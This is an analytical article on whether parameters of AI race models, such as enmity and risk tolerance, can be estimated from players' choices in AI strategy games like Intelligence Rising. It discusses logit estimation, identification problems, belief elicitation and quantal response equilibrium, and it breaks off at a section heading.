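# Estimating race-model parameters from players' choices in AI strategy games

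## Race models, their parameters and AI strategy games

A race model is a mathematical model of rivals who choose between developing a technology faster and developing it more safely. Economists and AI researchers use such models to study companies and states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence, where rushing may cause a catastrophe. An AI strategy game is a facilitated session in which people play those companies and states and decide what to do each turn. It is also called a tabletop exercise or, in security circles, a wargame. Race models need values for how much risk the racers accept, how much they value winning and how much safety they give up for speed. Players in strategy games make choices about the same things, so it might be possible to estimate these values from their choices.

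### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

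Each team puts a value of 1 on its own success, 0 on a disaster, and 1 − *e* on a rival's success, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random and uniformly distributed between 0 and µ. Cutting safety can add at most one point to a team's score, so when µ is high, capability decides the race and cutting safety gives little advantage. It gives a larger advantage when µ is low.

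In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, because its own victory is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The team therefore gains ε*se*/µ from the higher chance of winning, but loses ε/*n* from the extra risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), which is a Nash equilibrium because no team gains by changing its safety level alone. The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ reaches *en*.

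The authors solve two further cases. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take greater risks. When everyone knows everything, what matters is the gap Δ between the two best teams. Unless the gap is at least as large as *e*, the leader has to cut its safety to Δ/*e*, because at any higher level the runner-up would do better to skimp on precautions and overtake it than to let it win. Once the leader is down at Δ/*e*, overtaking it is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and the leader has no reason to go lower. Setting µ = 1 in the formulas for the three cases gives these probabilities of disaster:

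| Teams | Enmity | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In a two-team race where neither team knows any team's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. Anyone using the model for advice would therefore need to know *e* fairly well, but the paper contains no measurements of it or anything else. The model assumes that all teams feel the same enmity, that capability is uniformly distributed, that the team with the highest score always wins, and that teams settle at the equilibrium. The paper's graphs vary *e*, µ and *n*, which is a reasonable way to learn how a race might work but doesn't show which values match the real world.

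Some of the model's conclusions reverse when its parameters change. Extra teams always raise the danger when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, or know everybody's. When each team knows only its own, the effect depends on µ. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At µ = 6 it lowers the risk from about 2% to about 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. The paper's best-known claim, that teams are more dangerous when they know more about each other, also depends on the rule that the best score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), replaces that rule with one in which a lead only improves the odds. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge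 only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees a win.

### Newer models and the same missing numbers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of an existential disaster ("doom" in the paper) but slows the firm down. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts more of them toward speed and makes doom more likely once AGI arrives.

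The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative but firms keep racing. In an account published by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it makes doom more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below this critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms then spend some of them on precautions. A government deciding whether to restrict computing power would therefore want to know the critical number. The expected payoff from AGI turns negative at that number, so it must depend on how much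 firms gain by winning and how much they think they would lose in a disaster, neither of which appears on a balance sheet.

It is an open question whether more competition makes a race more or less reckless. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier model by one of the same authors, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further players make the race less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium in that model, so an average over many people would be the wrong number to estimate, however precise.

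In two more models, the type of race depends on the value of a parameter. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Arriving first is worth *A* and second *B*, and acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable alongside mutual acceleration, and the problem is one of trust. When *x* = 0.3, for example, restraint can hold only if the shared cost is more than a fifth of the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Koh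 (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar division for two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at its own rate. They compare two possible equilibria, racing and pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard of disaster is low, only pacing is when it is high, and both are in between.

### The three quantities

Risk tolerance is how readily a person accepts a gamble over outcomes of known size. Someone who prefers a certain $40 to a coin flip for $100 has less of it than someone who takes the flip. Armstrong and colleagues have no separate symbol for it. Their teams maximise expected utility, so the utility scale from 0 to 1 already includes each team's attitude to gambles. An estimate of enmity inferred from risky choices would include that attitude too.

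The value of winning is what an actor gains by coming first, including any satisfaction beyond the prize itself. It is *e* in Armstrong and colleagues' model and *A* − *B* in the RAND report. It might include revenue and prestige for a company, or security from a feared rival for a state.

Willingness to trade safety for speed is the additional risk of disaster an actor will accept for a given improvement in its chance of coming first. In most race models this is a result rather than an input. It depends on the other two quantities, on the actor's belief about the risk of disaster *r* (the probability that deploying now ends in catastrophe), and on the chance of losing by waiting *q* (the probability the actor assigns to a rival winning if the actor delays). An actor may therefore cut safety because it thinks a rival is two weeks behind, not because it is daring.

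### Calibrating a model and testing it

Calibrating a model means setting its parameters so that it agrees with data. To test the model, the modeller keeps those parameters fixed and checks whether it also matches data that were not used to set them. Agreement with the calibration data is not evidence for the model, because the parameters were chosen to produce that agreement.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that divide their computing power between research and other uses and compete for a commercial prize. He labels every input by its origin. Several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a period of 18 months from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that outdoes human experts in every domain, and a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. He assumes that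 the prize makes up half of what the companies stand to gain. Another parameter sets how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning the prize. To choose its value, Gan imposes a research share of 50% and picks the value at which companies in the model put that share of their computing power into research. At that value, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

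The value of 2.5 is what the rest of the model requires for companies to race as fast as they do in the scenario, not something anyone observed. Gan writes that the numbers "are not estimates". He also points out that the research share determines only the product of two parameters, the sensitivity to early arrival and the size of the prize, so he has to assume one to obtain the other. Halving the sensitivity lowers research from 50% of computing power to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling it raises research to its ceiling of 95%.

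Calibration can fail, so it provides a weak check on the model. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, for example, no value of the sensitivity makes a 50% share an equilibrium. A stronger test might be to fit the parameter to how companies behaved with two serious competitors, then see whether the model predicts what they did when a third arrived.

### What happens in a strategy game

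The best-documented AI strategy game is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Sessions usually had 8 to 12 participants in teams of two or three. In the basic design, two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Participants came from a range of settings, including think tanks, university courses, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 sessions included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry a lot about AI risk.

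Each turn, a team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and allocates its research effort across a chart of AI technologies that unlock one another. All teams commit before they see what the others have done, and a team may keep its decisions secret. The facilitator, who runs the session, then resolves all the decisions at once, using scores for each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Later versions added conditions under which a team wins or everybody loses.

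Much of the outcome depends on the facilitator's judgement. If a government team announces that it is nationalising a company, the facilitator decides whether this works and what follows. The facilitator also decides how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed on this. The game is mainly meant for teaching, and a flexible facilitator probably suits that purpose.

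Intelligence Rising need not set payoffs or the chance of disaster in advance, which is a serious drawback for measurement. In a laboratory experiment with fixed payoffs, the experimenter decides beforehand what every combination of choices earns, explains this to the participants and pays them accordingly. If the instructions state a 20% chance of disaster, a participant who goes ahead has accepted a 20% risk. In Intelligence Rising, a team that deploys its system may have thought the danger was 5% or 50%, and the facilitator may have had a third number in mind, or none. But the game allows a wider range of actions. Players can bluff, steal a rival's model, or sign a treaty and break it, none of which fits easily into a table of payoffs.

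### Taking the numbers from play

The proposal is to record when teams in a strategy game deploy, how much effort they give to safety and how close they think their rivals are, and then find the values of enmity or risk tolerance under which a race model would produce the same choices. Games are attractive for this because heads of government and chief executives will not sit for experiments, and the situation the models describe has never occurred, so there is no historical record to fit. Some participants in these games have inside knowledge of the field. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also report that races between the companies generally emerge, which is at least the behaviour the models describe.

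There are four reasons for doubt, some easier to fix than others. First, players are neither rewarded for acting as the real actor would nor penalised for imitating that actor poorly. A psychologist or economist would want an incentive-compatible task, which pays people so that acting on their true preferences is in their interest. Even that would not be enough here, because the preferences in question are somebody else's. A participant playing China's leadership may be trying to win, to learn something or to make the game interesting.

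The stakes are also tiny. A disaster is the worst outcome in the model, but in a game session it leads only to a grim closing narration and a discussion. Players might gamble more freely than they would with a fortune at risk and nobody watching, or they might act more responsibly.

A game's wording may also influence players' choices. A framing effect is a change in choices caused by how a problem is described while its payoffs stay the same, and an AI strategy game consists largely of description. Calling the situation a race, or listing a "collective loss" among the possible endings, hints to players what sort of story they are in. The materials for Intelligence Rising cannot be neutral about catastrophic risk, since raising awareness of it is one of the game's declared purposes.

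Finally, the 43 sessions run over almost four years took a lot of work, but they are a small sample. There are fewer independent observations than decisions, because each team reacts to the others and all of them react to the same facilitator. Testing whether a third competitor makes people cut safety would require many sessions that differ in the number of competitors and in little else.

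## What a single choice can and cannot reveal

### The deployment rule

In the simplest version of the problem, an actor has built a powerful AI system that might be unsafe. The actor can deploy it now or make it safe first. Armstrong and colleagues score outcomes from 0 for a disaster to 1 for the actor's own safe victory, with a rival's safe victory worth 1 minus the actor's enmity *e*.

If the actor deploys, disaster follows with probability *r*, so deploying is worth 1 − *r* on average. If it waits, that risk disappears, but a rival wins with probability *q*. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (1 − *e*), which comes to 1 − *qe*. Deploying is better when 1 − *r* is larger than 1 − *qe*, or more simply when

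*r* < *q* × *e*

An actor with an enmity of 0.6 and an even chance of losing by waiting will deploy at any risk of disaster below 30%.

In this small model, measuring enmity, *e*, also measures the actor's willingness to trade safety for speed. If *q*, the chance of losing, rises by ten percentage points, the highest risk of disaster the actor will accept rises by ten times *e* points. With *e* = 0.4, that is four points.

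Unlike the Armstrong model, this rule assumes that a rival's victory would be safe. If the actor thinks a rival's AI would cause a disaster with probability *f*, waiting looks worse, and the rule becomes *r* < *q* × (*e* + *f*(1 − *e*)). An actor with *e* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.2 makes the same choices as one with *e* = 0.52 who trusts the rival's AI completely. Someone who argues that their company must win because its competitors are careless may therefore have very little enmity but will choose like someone with a lot of it.

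### One choice gives only an inequality

Suppose a team deploys at *r* = 0.3 and an observer knows nothing else. The observer can conclude that *qe* is above 0.3. This fits two teams equally well: one that is nearly certain to lose by waiting but does not much mind losing (*q* = 0.9, *e* = 0.4), and one that will probably win anyway but would hate to lose (*q* = 0.4, *e* = 0.9). Both products are 0.36. If every combination of *q* and *e* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the choice rules out about two-thirds of them, but enmity (*e*) can still be anything from just over 0.3 to 1.

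Knowing *q* helps, but a single choice still gives only a bound on *e*. If *q* is 0.5, deploying at *r* = 0.3 shows that *e* is above 0.6, and waiting would have shown that it is below 0.6. Choices between gambles generally work this way. In *Risk, uncertainty and discrete choice models*, de Palma, Ben-Akiva and colleagues (2008) give the example of a person who prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. If *U* is the person's utility for money and *U*(0) = 0, this choice shows only that *U*(3,000) is more than 0.8 × *U*(4,000).

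A choice can also imply an *e* above 1. A team that accepts *q* = 0.4 and deploys at *r* = 0.5 must have an enmity above 1.25, which would mean it prefers a disaster to the rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their analysis. In a game, it seems more likely that the players did not believe the numbers or wanted to see what would happen.

Further choices by the same player narrow the range. With *q* fixed at 0.5, an experimenter can start at *r* = 0.25, raise the risk if the player deploys and lower it if the player waits, halving the remaining range each time. Five consistent answers locate *e* to within about 0.03. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, an observer who sees a person make enough choices between pairs of options can approximate that person's preferences over all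 the options. This holds even if some of the choices are mistakes and the observer does not know how common mistakes are. But it requires a great many choices from one person, and a team in a strategy game makes a handful of deployment decisions at most, each in different circumstances.

### Enmity already contains the attitude to risk

In expected utility theory, a rival's safe victory has a utility of 0.4 for an actor if the actor would be indifferent between that victory for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of its own victory and a 60% chance of disaster. The corresponding enmity of 0.6 could come from a strong dislike of losing, or from a milder dislike combined with a willingness to gamble.

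Suppose, for example, that an experimenter pays a player $100 for winning, $50 if the rival wins and nothing after a disaster. A risk-neutral player values $50 half as much as $100, so *e* is 0.5. A more cautious player, whose utility is the square root of the money, values $50 about 0.71 times as much as $100, so *e* is 0.29. A third player, who is risk-neutral but gets $71 if the rival wins, also has an *e* of 0.29 and would make the same choices as the cautious player in every race. The experimenter can tell the second and third players apart only by knowing what each gets if the rival wins.

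Nobody has such a scale for the outcomes of a real AI race. We can learn whether a Chinese victory is worth half as much as an American one to American leaders only from what those leaders choose or would choose. Choices about the real stakes could therefore reveal *e*, but not how much of it comes from risk tolerance and how much from the value of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model needs only *e*, but the distinction matters when someone wants to apply the estimate to a different situation. If a new treaty made second place more attractive, *e* would fall by an amount that depends on the leaders' attitude to risk.

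All of this assumes that people maximize expected utility, and they often don't. People who prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 commonly also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The first preference implies that *U*(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × *U*(4,000), and the second implies that it is less. This is a version of the Allais paradox. A popular explanation is that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and de Palma and colleagues warn that ignoring this distorts any measurement of utility.

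It would also distort estimates of enmity. Suppose a player treats a 95% chance of success as if it were 85%, and is indifferent between deploying and not deploying when *r* is 5% and *q* is 50%. An analyst who took the probabilities at face value would estimate enmity as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. But the player is acting on a 15% risk, so the true figure is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. This error is worst for small risks of disaster, and the risks a real AI company would accept might well be small.

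### Estimating enmity from many choices

People are not perfectly consistent, and they do not all switch from waiting to deploying at exactly *r* = *qe*. The usual remedy is a logit choice rule, in which the probability of deploying rises smoothly as deploying becomes more attractive:

P(deploy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(*qe* − *r*)))

The number λ (lambda) measures how sharply choices respond to the difference between *qe* and *r*. At λ = 0, players are equally likely to deploy or not, whatever the difference. When *qe* exceeds *r* by 0.06, 65% of players deploy if λ is 10, and 95% if λ is 50. When *r* equals *qe*, half the players deploy at any value of λ.

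Under this rule, the log odds of deploying, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), equal λ*e* × *q* − λ × *r*. A standard logit regression of players' decisions on *q* and *r*, with no constant term, therefore has coefficients of λ*e* on *q* and −λ on *r*. Dividing the first coefficient by the second and dropping the minus sign gives *e*.

Here is an invented example with three groups of players:

| Risk of disaster *r* | Chance of losing by waiting *q* | Share who deploy | Log odds |
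|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 88% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 90% | 92% | 2.4 |

Raising *r* by 0.2 lowers the log odds by 2, so λ is 10. Raising *q* by 0.4 increases them by 2.4, so λ*e* is 6, and *e* is 0.6. These values also correctly predict that exactly half of the middle group will deploy, which is a small test of the rule. If players liked deploying for its own sake, perhaps because waiting is dull, more than half of that group would have deployed. An analyst can allow for this preference by adding a constant to the regression.

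Groups in real data will not fit the rule so neatly, so the analyst estimates *e* and λ by maximum likelihood. Let *d* be 1 for a player who deploys and 0 for one who waits. Each player contributes *d* × ln P + (1 − *d*) × ln(1 − P) to the log-likelihood, where P is the probability, under the rule, that a player with that *r* and *q* deploys. A computer then searches for the values of *e* and λ that maximize the log-likelihood.

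In ordinary uses of the logit model, the scale parameter λ is a nuisance. The data determine only its products with the other coefficients, as Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model*. Enmity is a ratio of two of these products, so λ cancels out. Attentive experts might have coefficients of 12 and −30 and distracted students 4 and −10, but both groups would have an enmity of 0.4.

#### Why *r* and *q* have to vary

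A parameter is identified if unlimited data would single out one value for it. Suppose every player faces *r* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, and 73% deploy. The log odds of deploying are then 1, so λ(0.5*e* − 0.3) must equal 1. This holds for *e* = 0.8 with λ = 10, for *e* = 0.7 with λ = 20, and for *e* = 0.62 with λ = 100. Data from more players in the same situation would not distinguish between these pairs.

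The two probabilities also have to vary separately. If *q* were always twice *r*, the index would reduce to λ*r*(2*e* − 1), and the data could not separate *e* from λ. The two might rise together in a strategy game, since a rival close behind makes losing more likely and leaves less time for safety testing.

Estimates can also be biased when players' own choices determine the risk they face. Woerman's lecture slides on the logit model, *Week 4*, give the example of commuters choosing between car and bus. People who like buses tend to live near bus stops, so comparing people at different distances from a stop mixes up the effect of distance with the effect of taste. Similarly, a strategy-game team that cares little about safety will invest little in it, end up with a high *r*, and deploy anyway. An analyst who saw teams deploying at high risk would conclude that players hardly respond to *r*,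 and would estimate λ too low and *e* too high. An experiment avoids this by assigning *r* and *q* at random.

According to the slides, the basic logit model also cannot account for unobserved differences in taste, and one person's successive choices are unlikely to be independent. Both problems arise in strategy games, where the same team decides turn after turn. A single estimate of *e* for all players would also not identify the most reckless ones, who matter most in Polborn's model.

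#### How many players it takes

A ratio of two estimates can be much less reliable than either estimate alone. Economists face this problem when they estimate what people will pay for something by dividing its coefficient by the coefficient on cost. Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, show that the standard error of such a ratio is undefined, because the cost coefficient might be arbitrarily close to zero, which would make the ratio arbitrarily large. They simulated a case in which both coefficients equal 1 and are just significant at the 5% level. The standard deviation of the ratio was 24 after a thousand random draws and almost 12,800 after a hundred million. The delta method, the standard approximation, gave only 0.51.

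According to a rule they cite, the approximation is adequate only when the denominator is at least 8.75 times its standard error. For enmity, the denominator is λ, the players' response to the risk of disaster. In the three-group example above, meeting this rule would take roughly 600 players making one decision each. The rule is conservative, and a rough estimate of *e* would need fewer players. Still, Intelligence Rising ran about 43 sessions in four years, and with four teams each, that many sessions would give only about 170 teams.

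Carson and Czajkowski constrain the denominator to have the correct sign, which here means writing λ as exp(δ) and estimating δ. This made the confidence interval substantially narrower in a small random sample they drew from an existing dataset. Even with this constraint, the estimated ratio can still be enormous if players barely respond to the risk.

#### The noise is an assumption too

The logit formula also assumes a particular distribution for the random part of people's choices. *Time will tell* (2018) emphasises that without some assumption about this distribution, noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences. If 65% of players deploy, most of them might prefer deploying, or they might slightly prefer waiting but make mistakes that lean towards deploying.

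The paper proposes response times as extra evidence, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. It derives a condition on the distribution of response times under which choices identify preferences whatever form the noise takes. A facilitator could easily time the teams, but I expect the data would be hard to interpret, because groups also take a long time when two members dislike each other or somebody is explaining the rules.

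### Preferences and beliefs

So far the analyst has known *r* and *q*. In a strategy game, players act on their own beliefs about both, and the analyst does not see those beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that this is a general problem for economists who work from choices alone, because many combinations of preferences and beliefs lead to the same choice.

His example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if not, both get nothing. Proposers often offer an even split, and experimental economists had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer, one who cares only about their own payoff and one who cares equally about both, and gives each kind three possible beliefs about how likely the responder is to accept.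 With $12 to divide, the best offers are:

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Cares only about own payoff | Cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for the full $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, including two that don't care about fairness. Under the belief in the middle row, the selfish and the fair proposer make the same offer.

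The deployment decision has the same structure. An analyst who varies *r* but doesn't know *q* can find the risk at which a player switches from deploying to waiting. If that risk is 0.36, then *qe* is 0.36, but the analyst cannot determine *q* and *e* separately. Players' beliefs about *r* cause a similar problem. If players privately halve whatever risk of disaster the facilitator announces, the analyst will estimate a true enmity of 0.4 as 0.8.

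Economists usually get around this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski finds this assumption implausible in most settings, because people trying to work out the odds face the same difficulties as the economists studying them. It can also lead to badly wrong conclusions. In earlier work on schooling, he showed that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what education will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings. The equivalent mistake with a strategy game would be to treat the facilitator's notes on how close each rival really was as the teams' beliefs. If the teams had no idea how close their rivals were, their decisions would not track the true *q*, and the analyst would conclude that they did not mind losing.

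### Designs that separate the parameters

#### Stating the probabilities

The simplest remedy is to tell players the values of *r* and *q* and settle the outcome by a random draw with those odds. The analyst can then use the stated values, as long as the players believe them. But players no longer have to judge how dangerous a system is and how close a rival has come, which is a large part of what the real actors would have to do.

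#### Eliciting beliefs

A facilitator can instead ask each player, just before the decision, for the percent chance of a disaster and the percent chance of losing by waiting. Manski recommends this approach and cites an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter (2002), who asked the players of a two-person game what they expected their opponent to do. Nyarko and Schotter paid for the answers with a proper scoring rule, under which players maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe. Under one such rule, the payment is 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and 1 − *p*² if it does not, where *p* is the reported probability.

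Scoring rules need an event that somebody can check, but nobody can check whether a team that deployed would have lost by waiting, or whether a team that waited would have caused a disaster by deploying. A facilitator could instead ask about something observable, such as the chance that a particular rival deploys this turn. In games like Intelligence Rising, the rivals' written orders would immediately show whether it did.

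An analyst who elicits beliefs has to assume that people report them faithfully, but not that the beliefs are accurate. Even the assumption of faithful reporting may fail for rare disasters. Manski describes a survey in which American 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20% on average, when the historical rate was 0.4%. The same teenagers gave sensible answers to most other questions, so it's hard to believe they were living as if one in five of them would soon die. A later review by Manski also covers research that questions whether people have well-defined probabilities in their heads.

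One of his suggestions is to let people answer with a range. This stops them from writing "50%" when they have no idea, and it makes the conclusions appropriately weaker. For example, a player might say that *q* is between 30% and 70%, believe that *r* is 30%, and deploy. Then *e* must be above 0.43 if the player acted on the top of the range and above 1 if they acted on the bottom, so the only safe conclusion is that *e* is above 0.43.

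Manski notes that even with data on both beliefs and choices, the analyst must make untestable assumptions about how preferences vary across the population. An estimate based on both will still not predict behaviour in a new situation, such as after a treaty, unless the analyst also knows how people's beliefs would change.

#### Varying the prize

Money prizes make it possible to separate beliefs, risk tolerance and the value of winning. Suppose that the winner of a race gets $100 and everyone gets nothing after a disaster. The experimenter gives each player three tasks and finds the highest *r* the player will accept in each:

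| Task | Payment for not gambling, or for losing | Highest *r* accepted (example) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble for $100 with no rival | $50 for certain | 50% | Risk tolerance |
| Race | $0 if the rival wins | 50% | *q* |
| Race | $50 if the rival wins | 30% | *q* × *e* |

In the race where losing pays nothing, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, so *e* is 1 and the highest acceptable *r* is *q*. This holds regardless of the player's attitude to risk or enjoyment of winning. In the example, *q* is 50%. When losing pays $50, the highest acceptable *r* drops to 30%, so *e* is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

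The gamble without a rival shows that this player is neutral to risk, so the money alone should make *e* 0.5. The extra 0.1 must come from winning itself. For 1 − *e* to equal 0.4, the $50 for losing must be 40% of what winning is worth, which makes winning worth $125. The player therefore values beating the rival at $25 on top of the prize. Economists have estimated this satisfaction from winning in contest experiments that carry no risk of disaster.

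The design has weak points. It assumes that people have the same attitude to risk in a solitary gamble as in a race, and that they care only about their own payments and winning. A generous player might prefer the rival's victory to a disaster even when the player gets nothing either way, because the rival would get $100. Changing the prize for losing might also change *q* itself. If both players get nothing for losing, each may expect the other to rush. The experimenter can reduce this problem by changing the payment for one player only, or by using a computer as the rival.

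### When the rival is deciding too

In a real race, *q* is not a fixed number, because whether the actor loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do, and their choices depend in turn on what they expect the actor to do. Nash equilibrium assumes that players make no mistakes. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) proposes an alternative in which players choose better options more often than worse ones and expect others to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that results when everyone expects those probabilities and responds to them with some error. With logit errors, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. The paper fits the model to data from a variety of experiments by maximum likelihood.

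For the deployment decision, take two identical actors and suppose that the one who waits loses exactly when the other deploys. This is a simplification, since it ignores what happens if both deploy at once. The chance of losing by waiting is then the probability *p* that the rival deploys, and the logit rule becomes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(*pe* − *r*)))

with *p* on both sides. Let *e* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3 and λ = 10. If each actor expects the other to deploy 10% of the time, *pe* is 0.08, which is far below *r*, and each does deploy about 10% of the time. If each expects 99%, *pe* is 0.79, and each deploys about 99% of the time. Both are equilibria. There is a third near 21%, but it is unstable, because a small change in expectations would send the actors towards one of the others.

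Two groups of players with the same enmity, facing the same risk, could therefore behave in opposite ways. An analyst who knew λ but assumed that *q* was 0.5 in both groups would estimate enmity at 0.16 in the first and 1.58 in the second. Using the equilibrium equation avoids this mistake, because *q* then comes from the rivals' behaviour. But the equation assumes that players correctly anticipate how often their rivals deploy, which is the sort of assumption Manski objects to. It might be reasonable for people who have played thirty rounds of the same game, but it is much less so for a team that spends a single afternoon playing rivals it has never met.

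A good fit is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type unless the analyst adds further assumptions about the errors. Assuming logit errors with the same λ throughout is one way to limit what the model can fit. If estimates of *e* and λ from one level of risk correctly predict how often people deploy at another, that is evidence for the model.

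Political scientists have faced the same problem with wars and crises. In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, Signorino (1999) built the other side's expected response into a statistical model of a crisis. He also tested the usual approach on data simulated from a known process. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) report that the inferences from ordinary logit regressions there were far from the truth, and sometimes the opposite of it. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* (2008) extends the quantal response approach to states that have private information and learn about each other over time, which is closer to a strategy game where teams hide their progress.

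Signorino (2003) also points out that researchers had applied such equilibrium models only to settings with fixed payoffs, such as laboratory experiments, where the unknown was the amount of error. Estimating enmity is harder because the payoffs are unknown. In a free-form strategy game the players' beliefs are also unknown, so there are more unknowns than a record of who deployed and when can determine.

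## The records of AI strategy games

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented AI strategy game, so its records are the obvious place to look for estimates of enmity, though its developers mostly had other aims. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version, presents the game as a way to explore possible futures, educate people and raise awareness. *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, adds the research purpose of studying how policy teams and students think about conflicts over AI. The public record so far consists mainly of the recollections of three people who ran the sessions.

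### Who played and what the facilitators kept

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 sessions, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. The five at conferences had 20 to 60 participants each. In the other 38, an existing group arranged to play together. Seven of these groups came from think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, seven from university courses, six from training courses outside universities, six from student societies and only four from AI companies. Twenty-one sessions took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though eight were fully remote.

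In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. The players were unusually expert. Their worries about AI were also unusual, because the developers recruited by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI strategy and AI risk.

Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the sessions, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, and some sessions had more than one facilitator. All three helped design the game and write the paper about it. After each session, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with the date, the group, any changes to the rules and an account of the main events. The form also asked how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage, military threats and agreements between states. The facilitators completed it for 17 of the 43 sessions. For about a quarter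 of sessions they also wrote a report for the client.

For the paper, a fourth author who had not facilitated any sessions gave each facilitator a document containing their own forms. The facilitators separately listed answers to three broad questions, including which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and then sorted the answers into clusters together.

This seems a reasonable way to pool the facilitators' impressions, but it loses most of the information needed to estimate enmity. As described, the form had no questions about how dangerous a team thought its system was or how close it thought its rivals were. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, so their reflections are not independent, and that as designers of the game they may push its stories in particular directions. According to CSER, the team also surveys participants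 before and after sessions, observes them during play, and plans to publish the results. If those surveys included questions about the chance of disaster, they would be more useful for estimating enmity than the facilitators' memories.

### How the rules encourage deployment

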